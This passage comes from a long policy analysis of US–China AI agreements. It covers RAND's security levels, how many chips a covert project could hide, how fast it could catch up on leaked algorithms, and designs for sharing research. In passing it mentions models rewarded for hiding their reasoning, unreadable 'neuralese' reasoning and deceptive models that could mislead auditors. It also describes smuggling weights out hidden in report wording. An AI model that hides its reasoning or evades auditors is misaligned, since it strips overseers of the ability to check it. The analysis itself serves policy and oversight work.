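| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Low |
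| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, staff screening, monitoring of transfers | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, shielded rooms, travel rules | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |
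| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Severe: security comes before convenience and keeping systems running |

The fourth level covers the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services, and the fifth covers their top-priority operations. RAND is more cautious about the fifth, saying only that someone could plausibly claim a system at that level would stop most of these attacks. RAND doesn't recommend a level or say which insights companies should keep secret.

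The report identifies 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain a research insight. The experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences. They judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit some common failings, such as careless handling of passwords or departing staff. Basic precautions are therefore worth taking even if a company can't keep out a determined government.

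The main defence is compartmentalisation, which divides the research into parts and limits how many any one person can see. RAND gives the example of a company with a secret recipe for training models with much less compute, where a researcher on the data team wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

With no compartments, a researcher who needs part of the recipe can see all of it, because a colleague posts it in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the training team gives her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, a member of that team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer checks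 the summary, and staff carry it by hand between two isolated buildings.

She gets her answer at every level, but each level takes longer. She also can't notice things in the recipe that nobody thought to put in the summary. METR had a similar difficulty when only a small group of its staff could discuss the companies' material. Strict compartments could therefore make safety research worse as well as slower.

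RAND gives no figure for the cost. Its experts mostly agreed that the highest security levels would be expensive and disruptive, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it. Most of the 20 experts came from security, while only one had a background in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under the restrictions had little say in the assessment.

The first two levels would cost little, and many companies probably have most of these measures already. The third resembles what defence contractors do. Companies would probably need government help to reach the top two, and the isolated buildings and vetted staff for the fifth could take years to arrange. A government that wants such protection in place when an agreement begins would have to start well before it signs.

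### What inspectors would add

An agreement that let a rival state's auditors into the laboratory would conflict with these defences. At RAND's fifth level, only people vetted by a single country may see the most sensitive insights, and the laboratory does not routinely share them with foreign governments or foreign staff. An American laboratory that regularly showed its training code to Chinese auditors couldn't meet these conditions. Its isolated buildings and encryption would still help keep out hackers and other countries' spies.

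In RAND's terms, an auditor who passed a method to a secret laboratory at home would be an insider threat, like a disloyal employee. But a company screens its employees, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and can report them to the police. The auditor's own government would choose him and might be the one asking for the method. An American court could jail Ding because he lived in the United States, but it would have little power over an auditor who had gone back to Beijing.

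Companies also train staff to be careful when a stranger steers a conversation toward technical details. But an auditor's job is to ask about such details, and the agreement would require staff to answer.

The laboratory could give each auditor access to only one compartment, such as the architecture or the scoring code. But the auditors could combine what they had learned once they were home. If the agreement somehow prevented that, they might miss dangers that arise only from how the parts work together, such as a scoring program that rewards a model for hiding its reasoning.

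Some secrets would be safer to show an auditor than others. An auditor could spend a week checking a library of training environments for loopholes and remember only a small part of it, but an architecture or an optimiser is much easier to remember.

The total leakage would depend on how open the regime was, but the damage from a single disclosure depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted. An auditor who takes home a new optimiser that other developers would have found within two months gives his country a two-month head start, compared with two years for an architecture that would have stayed secret that long. Yet auditors have to see the architecture to judge whether they can trust a model's written reasoning.

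## How far could a covert project get on leaked algorithms?

A leaked method multiplies what a laboratory can do with the compute it already has, so a two-year head start helps a hidden laboratory with a million chips much more than it helps one with ten thousand.

### How many chips could a government hide?

Astral Codex Ten describes a worst case in which inspectors find only 98.5% of all chips, which is near the pessimistic end of what the Plan A team expects. The team's median estimate is that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute (80% range: 0.1% to 1.4%) if it prepared skilfully for a year before the deal, even with competent American countermeasures. The team thinks the United States could probably hide a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

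The team's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which gives these amounts:

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that inspectors miss in the worst case | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Top of the range for diversion | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Median for diversion | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
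| Bottom of the range for diversion | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The AI Futures Project gave the figure of 500,000 when a reader asked why the hidden project in its scenario was so slow. Another reader found a median three times as high, 1.5 million, in the team's analysis, and a team member replied that this figure didn't yet account for detection. So 1.5 million seems to be what a government could set aside, ignoring the risk of discovery. It is also 0.5% of 300 million, so it may refer to a date after the start of 2029, by which time the world has more chips.

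Current chip counts provide a rough check on the Plan A team's median estimate of the share of chips that will go untracked. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5%, untraced. That share is much larger than the team's estimate, but if the world total grows to 200 million, the same million chips will be only 0.5% of it. The estimate is therefore reasonable if governments can keep track of nearly all the chips that factories produce from now on, and too low if they can't.

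A secret laboratory would not have access to every smuggled chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and investigative reporting for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a little under half its median estimate of the true total. Companies are presumably already using most of these chips for ordinary business, so a government would have to take them away. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes a lot of compute that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and Beijing can't hide chips in somebody else's data center.

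A covert project with 500,000 chips would take almost a fifth of China's supply today, or about as many chips as six sites the size of Horinger. If the world total grows tenfold and China keeps its present share, the same project would take less than 2% of China's supply. A covert project therefore becomes easier to equip as the industry grows, even though its share of world compute may stay tiny.

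### Catching up with fewer chips

In the scenario, about 100 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development. A hidden project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much compute, so it would need algorithms 200 times better to match the effective compute the open projects had when the deal began.

Suppose the open projects' algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, and a fraction *f* of that progress leaks. The fraction is logarithmic. If *g* is 3 and half the progress leaks, the hidden project becomes √3, or about 1.7, times more efficient each year. If a tenth leaks, it improves by only about 12% a year. The time it needs to catch up is

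years = log 200 / (*f* × log *g*)

With threefold progress and complete leakage, this is 2.30 / 0.477, or about 4.8 years. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Everything leaks | Half leaks | A tenth leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 3.0 years | 5.9 years | 30 years |
| 3x | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 48 years |
| 1.5x, under regulation | 13 years | 26 years | 131 years |

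By then the open projects may be far ahead again. The covert project is dangerous mainly if the agreement has kept the open projects near their old level, or if that level was already close to giving a decisive advantage.

Raising the number of hidden chips from 500,000 to 1.5 million saves a covert project exactly one year when algorithms improve threefold a year, because tripling the chips has the same effect as one year of progress. Slowing progress from 3x to 1.5x a year adds more than eight years if everything leaks. A government worried about covert projects may therefore gain more from holding back the algorithms that everyone can learn than from finding another half a million chips.

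The factor of 200 may also be too high, because it compares one secret project with all the open ones combined. If four equal companies shared the open compute, each would have 25 million H100-equivalents, and the secret project would need only a 50-fold improvement in algorithms to match one of them. If algorithms improve 3x a year and every improvement leaks, that takes 3.6 years. The project could also make up for some of its missing chips by training for longer. Training for a year instead of three months uses four times the compute, which would cut the required improvement to about 12-fold and the time to 2.3 years, but researchers would have to wait a year to find out whether the run had worked.

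The AI Futures Project's model gives a much longer wait. A reader calculated that the scenario's hidden project reaches AI better than the top human experts in about 2043, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, about a year later. Without a deal, the open race would have reached superintelligence by about 2031, a year or so after the deal takes full effect. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially if it could read all the published research. The team replied that compute drives progress and the covert project would have very little of it. Plan A is also designed to limit progress in algorithms and get most of its gains from additional chips, which a hidden laboratory can't copy.

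The simple formula gives a similar date of 2043 for a project that begins in 2030, if everything leaks but regulation holds progress to 1.5x a year. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula leaves out AI systems that speed up their own development. That speed-up is presumably why reaching superintelligence takes only one more year in the scenario.

It is doubtful that governments could hold progress to 1.5x a year. Another reader of the plan imagined an Indian company publishing a paper on training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the data also makes the model more capable, though the usual benchmarks don't show it. By the time American officials raise this with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The reader thinks this kind of regulation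 could slow progress by no more than half, from 3x to about 1.7x a year. At that rate, the hidden project would catch up after 9.6 years if everything leaked.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

RAND cites research in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which implies progress of 2.8x a year. The estimated halving time ranges from five to 14 months, which means 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about 4x.

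We can also check this against IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, which implies that effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year. If developers' physical compute grows four- or fivefold a year, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about three.

Algorithmic progress may have sped up since. METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing 1.3 to 3 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. An increase in algorithmic progress from 3x to 6x a year would be a speed-up of about 1.6 times on a logarithmic scale, which is within that range. But capabilities also improve when companies buy more chips, so METR's estimate isn't enough to conclude that algorithmic progress has reached 6x a year.

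These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The eight-month estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of the improvements in post-training that have made models better at reasoning and long tasks. Some analysts count better training data as algorithmic progress and others don't. Estimates also depend on whether analysts look at the company that reaches a capability first or at those that follow, which can train on the leader's answers and catch up more cheaply. And companies rarely publish enough about their experiments for anyone to tell whether a gain came from a better method or a larger budget.

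Another reason is that some algorithms help less at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. Together with estimates from other research, this accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5x a year. They could explain most of the rest only by looking at large models. The biggest contribution came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute. A developer with few chips would have seen much slower progress than the 22,000-fold estimate implies.

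### What leaked methods can't replace

This dependence on scale would slow a covert project in the same way as incomplete leakage. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten at the open laboratories' scale, but only by a factor of three at the hidden project's scale. On a logarithmic scale, the project gets 48% of the benefit, even if it knows every detail of the method. If all progress followed this pattern, the 4.8 years in the table would become about ten.

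But half a million H100-equivalents is still a lot of computing power, about a tenth of what Google owned at the end of 2025. The models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments needed far less. A hidden project of this size could use many methods that a university could not. It would have more trouble if its chips were scattered over many sites, because a large training run needs fast connections between chips.

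The project would also need compute for experiments. Published results would save it from repeating the open laboratories' failures, but it would still have to adapt each method to its own chips and data, and test it before starting a long run. If this work took half its compute, the gap would grow from 200-fold to 400-fold. That would add about eight months at 3x a year, or 21 months at 1.5x.

If open research stopped altogether, the project would have to find new methods itself. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project why governments don't simply dismantle the factories that make AI chips, one of the plan's authors described a hypothetical hidden project with 100,000 chips that had improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 over ten years. That is 1.3x to 1.6x a year, far slower than today. Yet in a world that had given up most of its computers, such a project might be only a few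 years from automating AI research, with no strong rival.

Hidden chips also wear out, and an agreement that controlled the factories would make them hard to replace. The reader who proposed dismantling the factories believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. Even if only half fail in that time, a project with no replacements loses about 13% of its compute each year. If algorithms improve 3x a year and all of that progress leaks, the loss extends the time the project needs to catch up from 4.8 years to 5.5. If they improve 1.5x a year, the time grows from 13 years to 20. If only a tenth of the progress leaks at that slower rate, the project loses compute faster than its algorithms improve and never catches up.

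The project would also lack the open laboratories' training environments. It could build its own, or train on the answers of the open projects' models (distillation), which Plan A would make available worldwide. IFP estimates that distillation is worth about six months, which corresponds to a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute. That one-off gain would save the hidden project just over a year if its effective compute were otherwise growing 3x a year.

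### A project that starts with the finished model

The calculation so far assumes that the hidden project has to train its models from scratch, but a government could copy the weights of its own companies' best models before an agreement began. The project could then run them immediately, though with 200 times less compute it could run far fewer copies than the open projects. The years in the table would then measure how long the project needs to start developing new models at the pace the open projects had reached when the agreement began.

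A covert project could also steal a rival's weights. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told a US congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI used to be limited but are growing, as the best models start to give a tactical advantage in hacking. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, so Beijing would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The AI companies also have a backlog of thousands of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which makes them even more attractive targets.

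A stolen model would save a covert project the whole cost of training it. If the open projects raise their capability ceiling in 2035 and the covert project gets a stolen copy of a new model that year, it jumps to the 2035 level, however slowly its own algorithms have improved. It could then use leaked methods to improve the model further. A critic of total research transparency similarly worries that a newly published technique might make an open-weight model, which anyone can already download, dangerously capable.

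### If a new method needs very little compute

None of these estimates would hold if researchers discovered a way to build powerful AI with a thousandth of the compute. A project with only 1/200 of the chips it needed would then have five times as many as it needed.

Physics doesn't seem to rule out a covert project getting far on leaked algorithms. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about a million billion operations a second, roughly as many as one H100 chip. Half a million of these chips would then have the raw computing power of half a million brains, so an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do might achieve a great deal with them. Nobody knows how to design such an algorithm, and the brain estimate is very uncertain.

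Some readers of Plan A think this is its main weakness. One argued that rules for giant data centers won't prevent disaster if researchers can still publish freely, because somebody will probably find a much more efficient learning algorithm. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a new approach of this kind, thinks it would let tens of thousands of groups around the world train a superintelligence. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute, which makes a breakthrough in a small laboratory unlikely. But that figure describes past progress with existing methods, and the worry is that a new approach would break with them.

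The plan's supporters accept that a similar danger could develop more slowly. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a model that needs a city-sized data center today might one day need only the hardware of a university department. Any deal between the two governments would then depend on trust, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The post suggests getting what the world needs from the agreement within a few decades.

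Restricting publication would only partly solve this problem. The reader who wanted restrictions proposed that cleared Chinese and American researchers work in each other's laboratories, with the law forbidding them to spread what they learn. Someone asked what would happen if these researchers discovered an extremely efficient algorithm. Both governments would have it, and each could secretly run it on a small number of chips. The agreement would survive only if both governments feared the resulting AI so much that neither would use the algorithm, even if it suspected the other of doing so.

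### The chance of staying hidden

A covert project that needs ten years to become dangerous has to stay hidden for that long. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The figure gives little information about the other 1%, which would be 2 million H100-equivalents in the scenario. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule one out with complete confidence. It recommends using whistleblower programmes alongside technical methods, and notes that public information doesn't show how much intelligence agencies could find by combining everything they have.

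Inspectors need to search for covert projects as well as check declared sites thoroughly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this search as a separate task from monitoring declared laboratories and chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verification system is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route where discovery is least likely. If three checks would catch 95%, 90% and 40% of the violations they cover, the system's overall chance of catching a cheater is closer to 40% than to the 99.7% that would apply if the cheater had to get past all three. This is a simplification, since the route least likely to be discovered may be too expensive or too slow to be useful.

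The longer a covert project needs to catch up, the more likely it is to be exposed first. Suppose spies, inspectors and whistleblowers together have a 20% chance of exposing it in any given year. If everything leaks and algorithms improve threefold a year, the project needs 4.8 years to catch up and has a 34% chance of staying hidden that long. If only half leaks, it needs 9.6 years and has a 12% chance. With a 10% chance of exposure each year, the figures are 60% and 36%. The real chance of exposure would vary from year to year, and a project still hidden after five years might well be one that the inspectors' methods can't find.

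In the AI Futures Project's scenario, better lie detectors and inspection methods make the team very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without those advances, the team is less sure but still thinks the world would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. One of the plan's authors puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the open ones, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20%. Rodriguez and Cox write more confidently in their summary that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. The table supports that only if regulation slows algorithmic progress, or if much of what the open laboratories learn stays inside them.

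## How open should AI research be under an agreement?

Governments that sign an agreement have to decide how much research from openly operating laboratories can get out, because a covert project would depend on it. The AI Futures Project has compared four designs. Three allow developers to keep training new models and differ in who may see the research. The fourth stops large-scale research.

The group wants some conditions to hold in every design that allows new models. Each government must be able to check how the other uses its chips without having to trust it. Model weights must be safe even from a powerful state's spies. The public must be able to use up-to-date models, because people learn much more about a model by using it than by reading its test results.

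### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's plan for total research transparency would publish nearly all research but protect the model weights, using two kinds of data center. Inference data centers run finished models for customers. Anyone may send a request, but only the outputs of approved models may come out. Research data centers hold the chips for experiments and training runs, so they are where someone could build a dangerous new system. Companies would still own them, but several would share one campus, and both governments would have auditors and monitoring equipment there.

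Each campus sorts its information into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the model weights, some training data, some training settings and the activations, which are the numbers a model produces while it works. Nobody may look inside, including the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. Only people on the campus can read it directly.
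- The transparent public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus, and anyone in the world can read it.

Outsiders can request material from the second database, or ask an AI system on the campus to search the files and write a report. The answer then appears in the public database. Outsiders can also buy compute on the campus and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

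A cap on outgoing data of about one megabyte a second protects the model weights. People bid for this bandwidth in a continuous auction, and everyone can read what the winners take out. A megabyte holds about as much plain text as a long novel, so code and descriptions of methods would get out almost immediately, while a very large collection of training data would take longer.

The cap of one megabyte a second gives less protection than it may seem to. A thief using the whole connection could copy a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing weights over the network would take decades, which would be true if models were hundreds of times larger or if the thief could use only a small fraction of the connection. The thief's share would be limited, because they would have to buy bandwidth at the auction and disguise the weights as ordinary research in a database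 that anyone can inspect. Stealing one terabyte would take about 32 years if the thief could hide the weights in 0.1% of the traffic, and about three years at 1%.

The rules for using models depend on how dangerous the use is. AI systems that do AI research run inside the campus, under extra controls. Systems that help build robots or chips, or that do research relevant to pandemics, run in inference data centers that must log the systems' activity. Guards carry these logs to the campus by hand so that safety researchers can study them. Ordinary uses such as chatbots can run without stored records, but only on models behind the frontier.

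### Filtered transparency and algorithmic security

Filtered transparency puts the researchers inside the security boundary along with the chips. They do almost all their work at a guarded site, where American and Chinese auditors have enough access to check compliance with the agreement. Information can enter freely, but only three things can leave: model weights going to the inference data centers, auditors' reports that both sides have approved and perhaps redacted, and people.

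Suppose a company's scoring code accidentally rewards a model for hiding its reasoning. Under total research transparency, a graduate student in Brazil could read the code, spot the mistake and report it publicly. Under filtered transparency, someone inside the site would have to spot it. The public might later read that auditors had found a problem with the training and the company had fixed it, but they couldn't check the fix.

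With hardly any redactions, this design comes close to total research transparency. Heavy redactions make the reports less revealing, but they don't stop the largest leak, which is that researchers who leave the site at the end of a month take their knowledge of every new optimiser and architecture with them.

Algorithmic security stops that leak by keeping researchers and auditors in the sealed site for long periods and preventing them from sending messages out. Even their reports are dangerous, because someone could hide pieces of the model weights in the wording of a long document. The outside world might therefore receive only a periodic one-bit signal, a yes or a no. Finished models would still go to inference data centers, so the public could use them.

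Both governments would have to rely on the auditors' judgement. If the auditors' signal changed from yes to no, officials in Washington couldn't tell whether the auditors had found a deceptive model or a forged log. They would also have to approve Chinese systems whenever the signal stayed at yes, without being told why.

### A halt to large-scale research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants governments to stop developing it. Its staff have written a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition, each with a veto over its decisions. The halt would last until the dangers were under control, which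 might take decades.

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

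The upper limit is low, at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule on older models exists because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so nobody can stop people from running them, but inspectors could prevent large improvements to them.

Owners of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so small private clusters would be of little use for a banned run. But a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could pass the upper limit in about 34 minutes at full speed, so enforcing the limits depends on finding the chips.

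They also depend on stopping research. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run at the upper limit would achieve in five years what takes 243 times as much compute today. Eventually, even home computers would become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

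The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored sites
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better chip designs

A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain unrestricted.

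Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research because few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, based on the contributors listed on technical reports and an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on banned topics, keep track of where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. The draft also includes a whitelist of approved techniques. If inspectors found a new technique in a medium-sized training run, that would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

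MIRI's draft would still require some disclosure. A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors would learn little about algorithms, because every approved technique is already on a list that both governments can read, but the data might contain trade secrets.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI systems and the American lead, impose costs on industry, leak some sensitive information through inspections, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think racing to superintelligence would be worse when all these counts are taken together.

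### How much would leak?

The AI Futures Project estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach a covert project under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these very rough guesses, and because its members are not security experts, it would like people who are to make their own estimates. Even under total transparency, some progress would not reach a covert project, because some kinds don't spread easily. Filtered transparency would reduce leakage by less than a third compared with total transparency, because researchers can leave.

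One of Plan A's authors used these shares to estimate how much of all AI progress a covert project could use. The author assumed that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A project that lacks the chips can get the second half only by stealing the weights of a model that someone else has trained. The published totals fit this sum:

total leaked = ½ × share of algorithmic progress leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked

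| Design | Algorithms leaked | Weights leaked | Sum | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 33.5 + 5 | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 23.5 + 0.5 | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7 + 0.05 | 7% |

The paper's table labels the shares of 67%, 47% and 14% as "defended", which must be a mistake. If those shares were defended, the sealed site would leak the most and the totals would not add up.

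The same author estimates that 90% of safety-relevant information would reach governments and the public outside the sites under total research transparency, 40% under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security. These estimates give more weight to information that matters more for decisions.

The leaked shares also fit into the earlier calculation of how long a hidden project would need to make up for having 200 times less compute than the open projects:

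| Design | Safety information reaching the outside | Years to catch up if algorithms improve 3x a year | Years if they improve 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 90% | 7 | 20 |
| Filtered transparency | 40% | 10 | 28 |
| Algorithmic security | 0% | 34 | 93 |

At threefold progress, moving from total to filtered transparency would delay the hidden project by about three years but lose 50 percentage points of safety information. Sealing the site completely would add another 24 years of delay and lose the remaining 40 points. Filtered transparency is therefore a weak compromise if leaks are the main worry, although governments might accept it more easily than either extreme.

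All of this rests on guesses by a group that favours openness, and its members don't fully agree. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The researcher who made the leakage table writes elsewhere that planners should assume algorithms would leak entirely under total research transparency. In that case, the hidden project would need only 4.8 years at threefold progress.

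### Why the AI Futures Project still prefers openness

Plan A requires the two governments to agree on many technical questions, such as how capable the next models should be allowed to be and whether a new architecture is safe enough to permit. The AI Futures Project expects mistakes in these decisions to do more harm than covert projects. Rodriguez and Cox quote the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, who lists total research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

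Openness would let many more people check the regulators' reasoning and work on safety. Only a small fraction of the researchers who could study alignment have access to the newest models, because most work outside the leading companies. Under total research transparency, any of them could buy compute and test a model during training. Each country could also keep its own regulator, and the regulators could compare their rules and negotiate over the differences without a central body that holds secret information.

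Publishing a declared site's logs would make cheating there riskier. A company might split a banned training run into pieces and label them as harmless experiments. It might predict which checks a small, overworked team of auditors would run and prepare for them, but it couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders, some of them employed by its competitors, would try on the same logs.

The group's other main reason is to prevent abuse of power. A developer could secretly train a model to favour the company or its government, and users might never notice. If both governments' monitors recorded every step of the training and published the record, outsiders could trace the bias to its source. Under filtered transparency, American auditors might share the bias and leave it out of their report, while Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it or might not care.

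MIRI's researchers argue that better information would not be enough for regulators to make good decisions, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including any international standards body. If they are right, publishing the research would help a covert project without making the approved systems much safer. The AI Futures Project replies that people will learn to align advanced AI faster if they can study capable systems under close supervision. The choice between openness and a halt therefore depends largely on how fast alignment research could advance during the agreement, which neither group can show yet.

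In its announcement of Plan A, the AI Futures Project told a reader that a halt, which it presents as an alternative called Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A". The leakage table's author disagrees, because an agreement that is likely to break down eventually should produce as much safety research as possible before it does.

### Growing through compute

Plan A would limit the damage from leaks by holding back new algorithms and relying on extra chips for most of its progress. In the leakage sum, if compute provided 80% of progress instead of half, the total leaked under total research transparency would fall from 38% to about 21%. That is less than would leak under filtered transparency if compute provided half. In the catch-up calculation, an open regime that slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to about 2.2x a year would hold a covert project back as long as a filtered regime with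 progress still at 3x. To hold it back as long as algorithmic security would, the open regime would have to slow progress to less than 1.3x a year.

These comparisons make openness look somewhat better than it is, because governments could also restrict new algorithms under filtered transparency. The AI Futures Project argues that openness would make the restrictions easier to maintain. A company would have less reason to look for a better method if its competitors could immediately copy what it found.

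Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning to neuralese, for example, the unreadable kind described earlier, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a competitor does. Under total research transparency, each company could see that the others weren't pursuing neuralese, and would gain little by doing so first. Under filtered transparency, a company could still hope to keep the method to itself, and would have a motive to persuade the government that neuralese is less dangerous than it sounds.

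One reader objected that this ignores the advantage of being first, even with a method that others can copy. Another pointed out that Google published the transformer openly, and that such sharing has driven most technical progress. The leakage table's author accepted part of this, since many researchers enjoy making AI more capable whether or not it pays, and the whole industry would still gain from better models. Openness would probably weaken the commercial motive to find new methods, but it would also help researchers build on each other's work, so most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

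That regulation would be hard to design. Plan A uses cap and trade for several of its limits, in which a government fixes a total and companies buy and sell shares of it. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. A regulator can cap the number of chips, but new ideas have no obvious unit, so officials would have to argue about methods one at a time.

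Governments could instead restrict compute and let algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project accepts that this would be easier to enforce than its own proposal. One contributor to the scenario prefers this approach and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But if the open projects had fewer chips, half a million hidden chips would be a larger share of the total, and the covert project would have a smaller gap to close.

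### If someone finds a very efficient method

Holding back research might not prevent a discovery that makes powerful AI possible with very few chips. Everyone in the world would learn of such a discovery at about the same time under total research transparency, while under filtered transparency the American and Chinese auditors would learn of it, and their governments soon afterwards. Each government could then run such AI in secret, as described earlier.

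The reader who wanted legal limits on publication accepted most of this. He would prefer that only Washington and Beijing knew the method, rather than everyone, but he still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. He saw secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery. Kokotajlo replied that banning researchers from discussing certain ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that the usual objections to restricting speech also applied. Kokotajlo was open to a ban if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

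None of the three designs that allow new research solves this problem. Algorithmic security would delay the method's spread the longest, but the people in the sealed site would eventually have to leave. A halt makes the discovery less likely, though Scher and colleagues warn that their agreement would not withstand a new approach to AI that needs far less compute.

Governments that start with filtered transparency can publish more later, but they can't take back what they have already published. One reader noted that this favours plans that governments can still amend. However, waiting would exclude outsiders from the first decisions, when regulators know least.

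### If the agreement collapses

Members of the AI Futures Project put the ten-year chance of a breakdown at about 50% and of a successful covert project at about 20%. The leakage table's author thinks a covert project would lead to somewhat worse outcomes than a breakdown, by a factor of about 1.3. Weighting the 20% by that factor gives 26%, still well below 50%.

Past agreements give some support to the higher figure. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades but ended in 2026, after a suspension over Ukraine, and that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

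Total research transparency could make an agreement's collapse more dangerous. A reader imagined a pause at the level of Anthropic's Mythos model. Chinese developers would catch up during the pause, and nobody could gain a new lead because all research would be public. If the agreement then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence, when previously only Anthropic or a few others could have.

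The AI Futures Project wants many companies in many countries to have similar models, because it fears that a small group with the best AI could seize power. This supports spreading the technology while the agreement holds. The argument is weaker if the agreement collapses, because each of those companies could then start racing.

Plan A proposes making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its sites in a crisis, so as each withdrew, it would destroy its chips to keep the other from seizing them. Both would then rely on smaller stocks of chips at home, set aside under the agreement in roughly the pre-agreement proportions.

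This plan would have to work when the two governments trusted each other least, and it couldn't erase what people had learned. If algorithms improved by only 1.5x a year, they would be about 58 times as efficient after ten years. To restart the race with the same effective compute as before the agreement, the two countries could keep less than 2% of their original chips.

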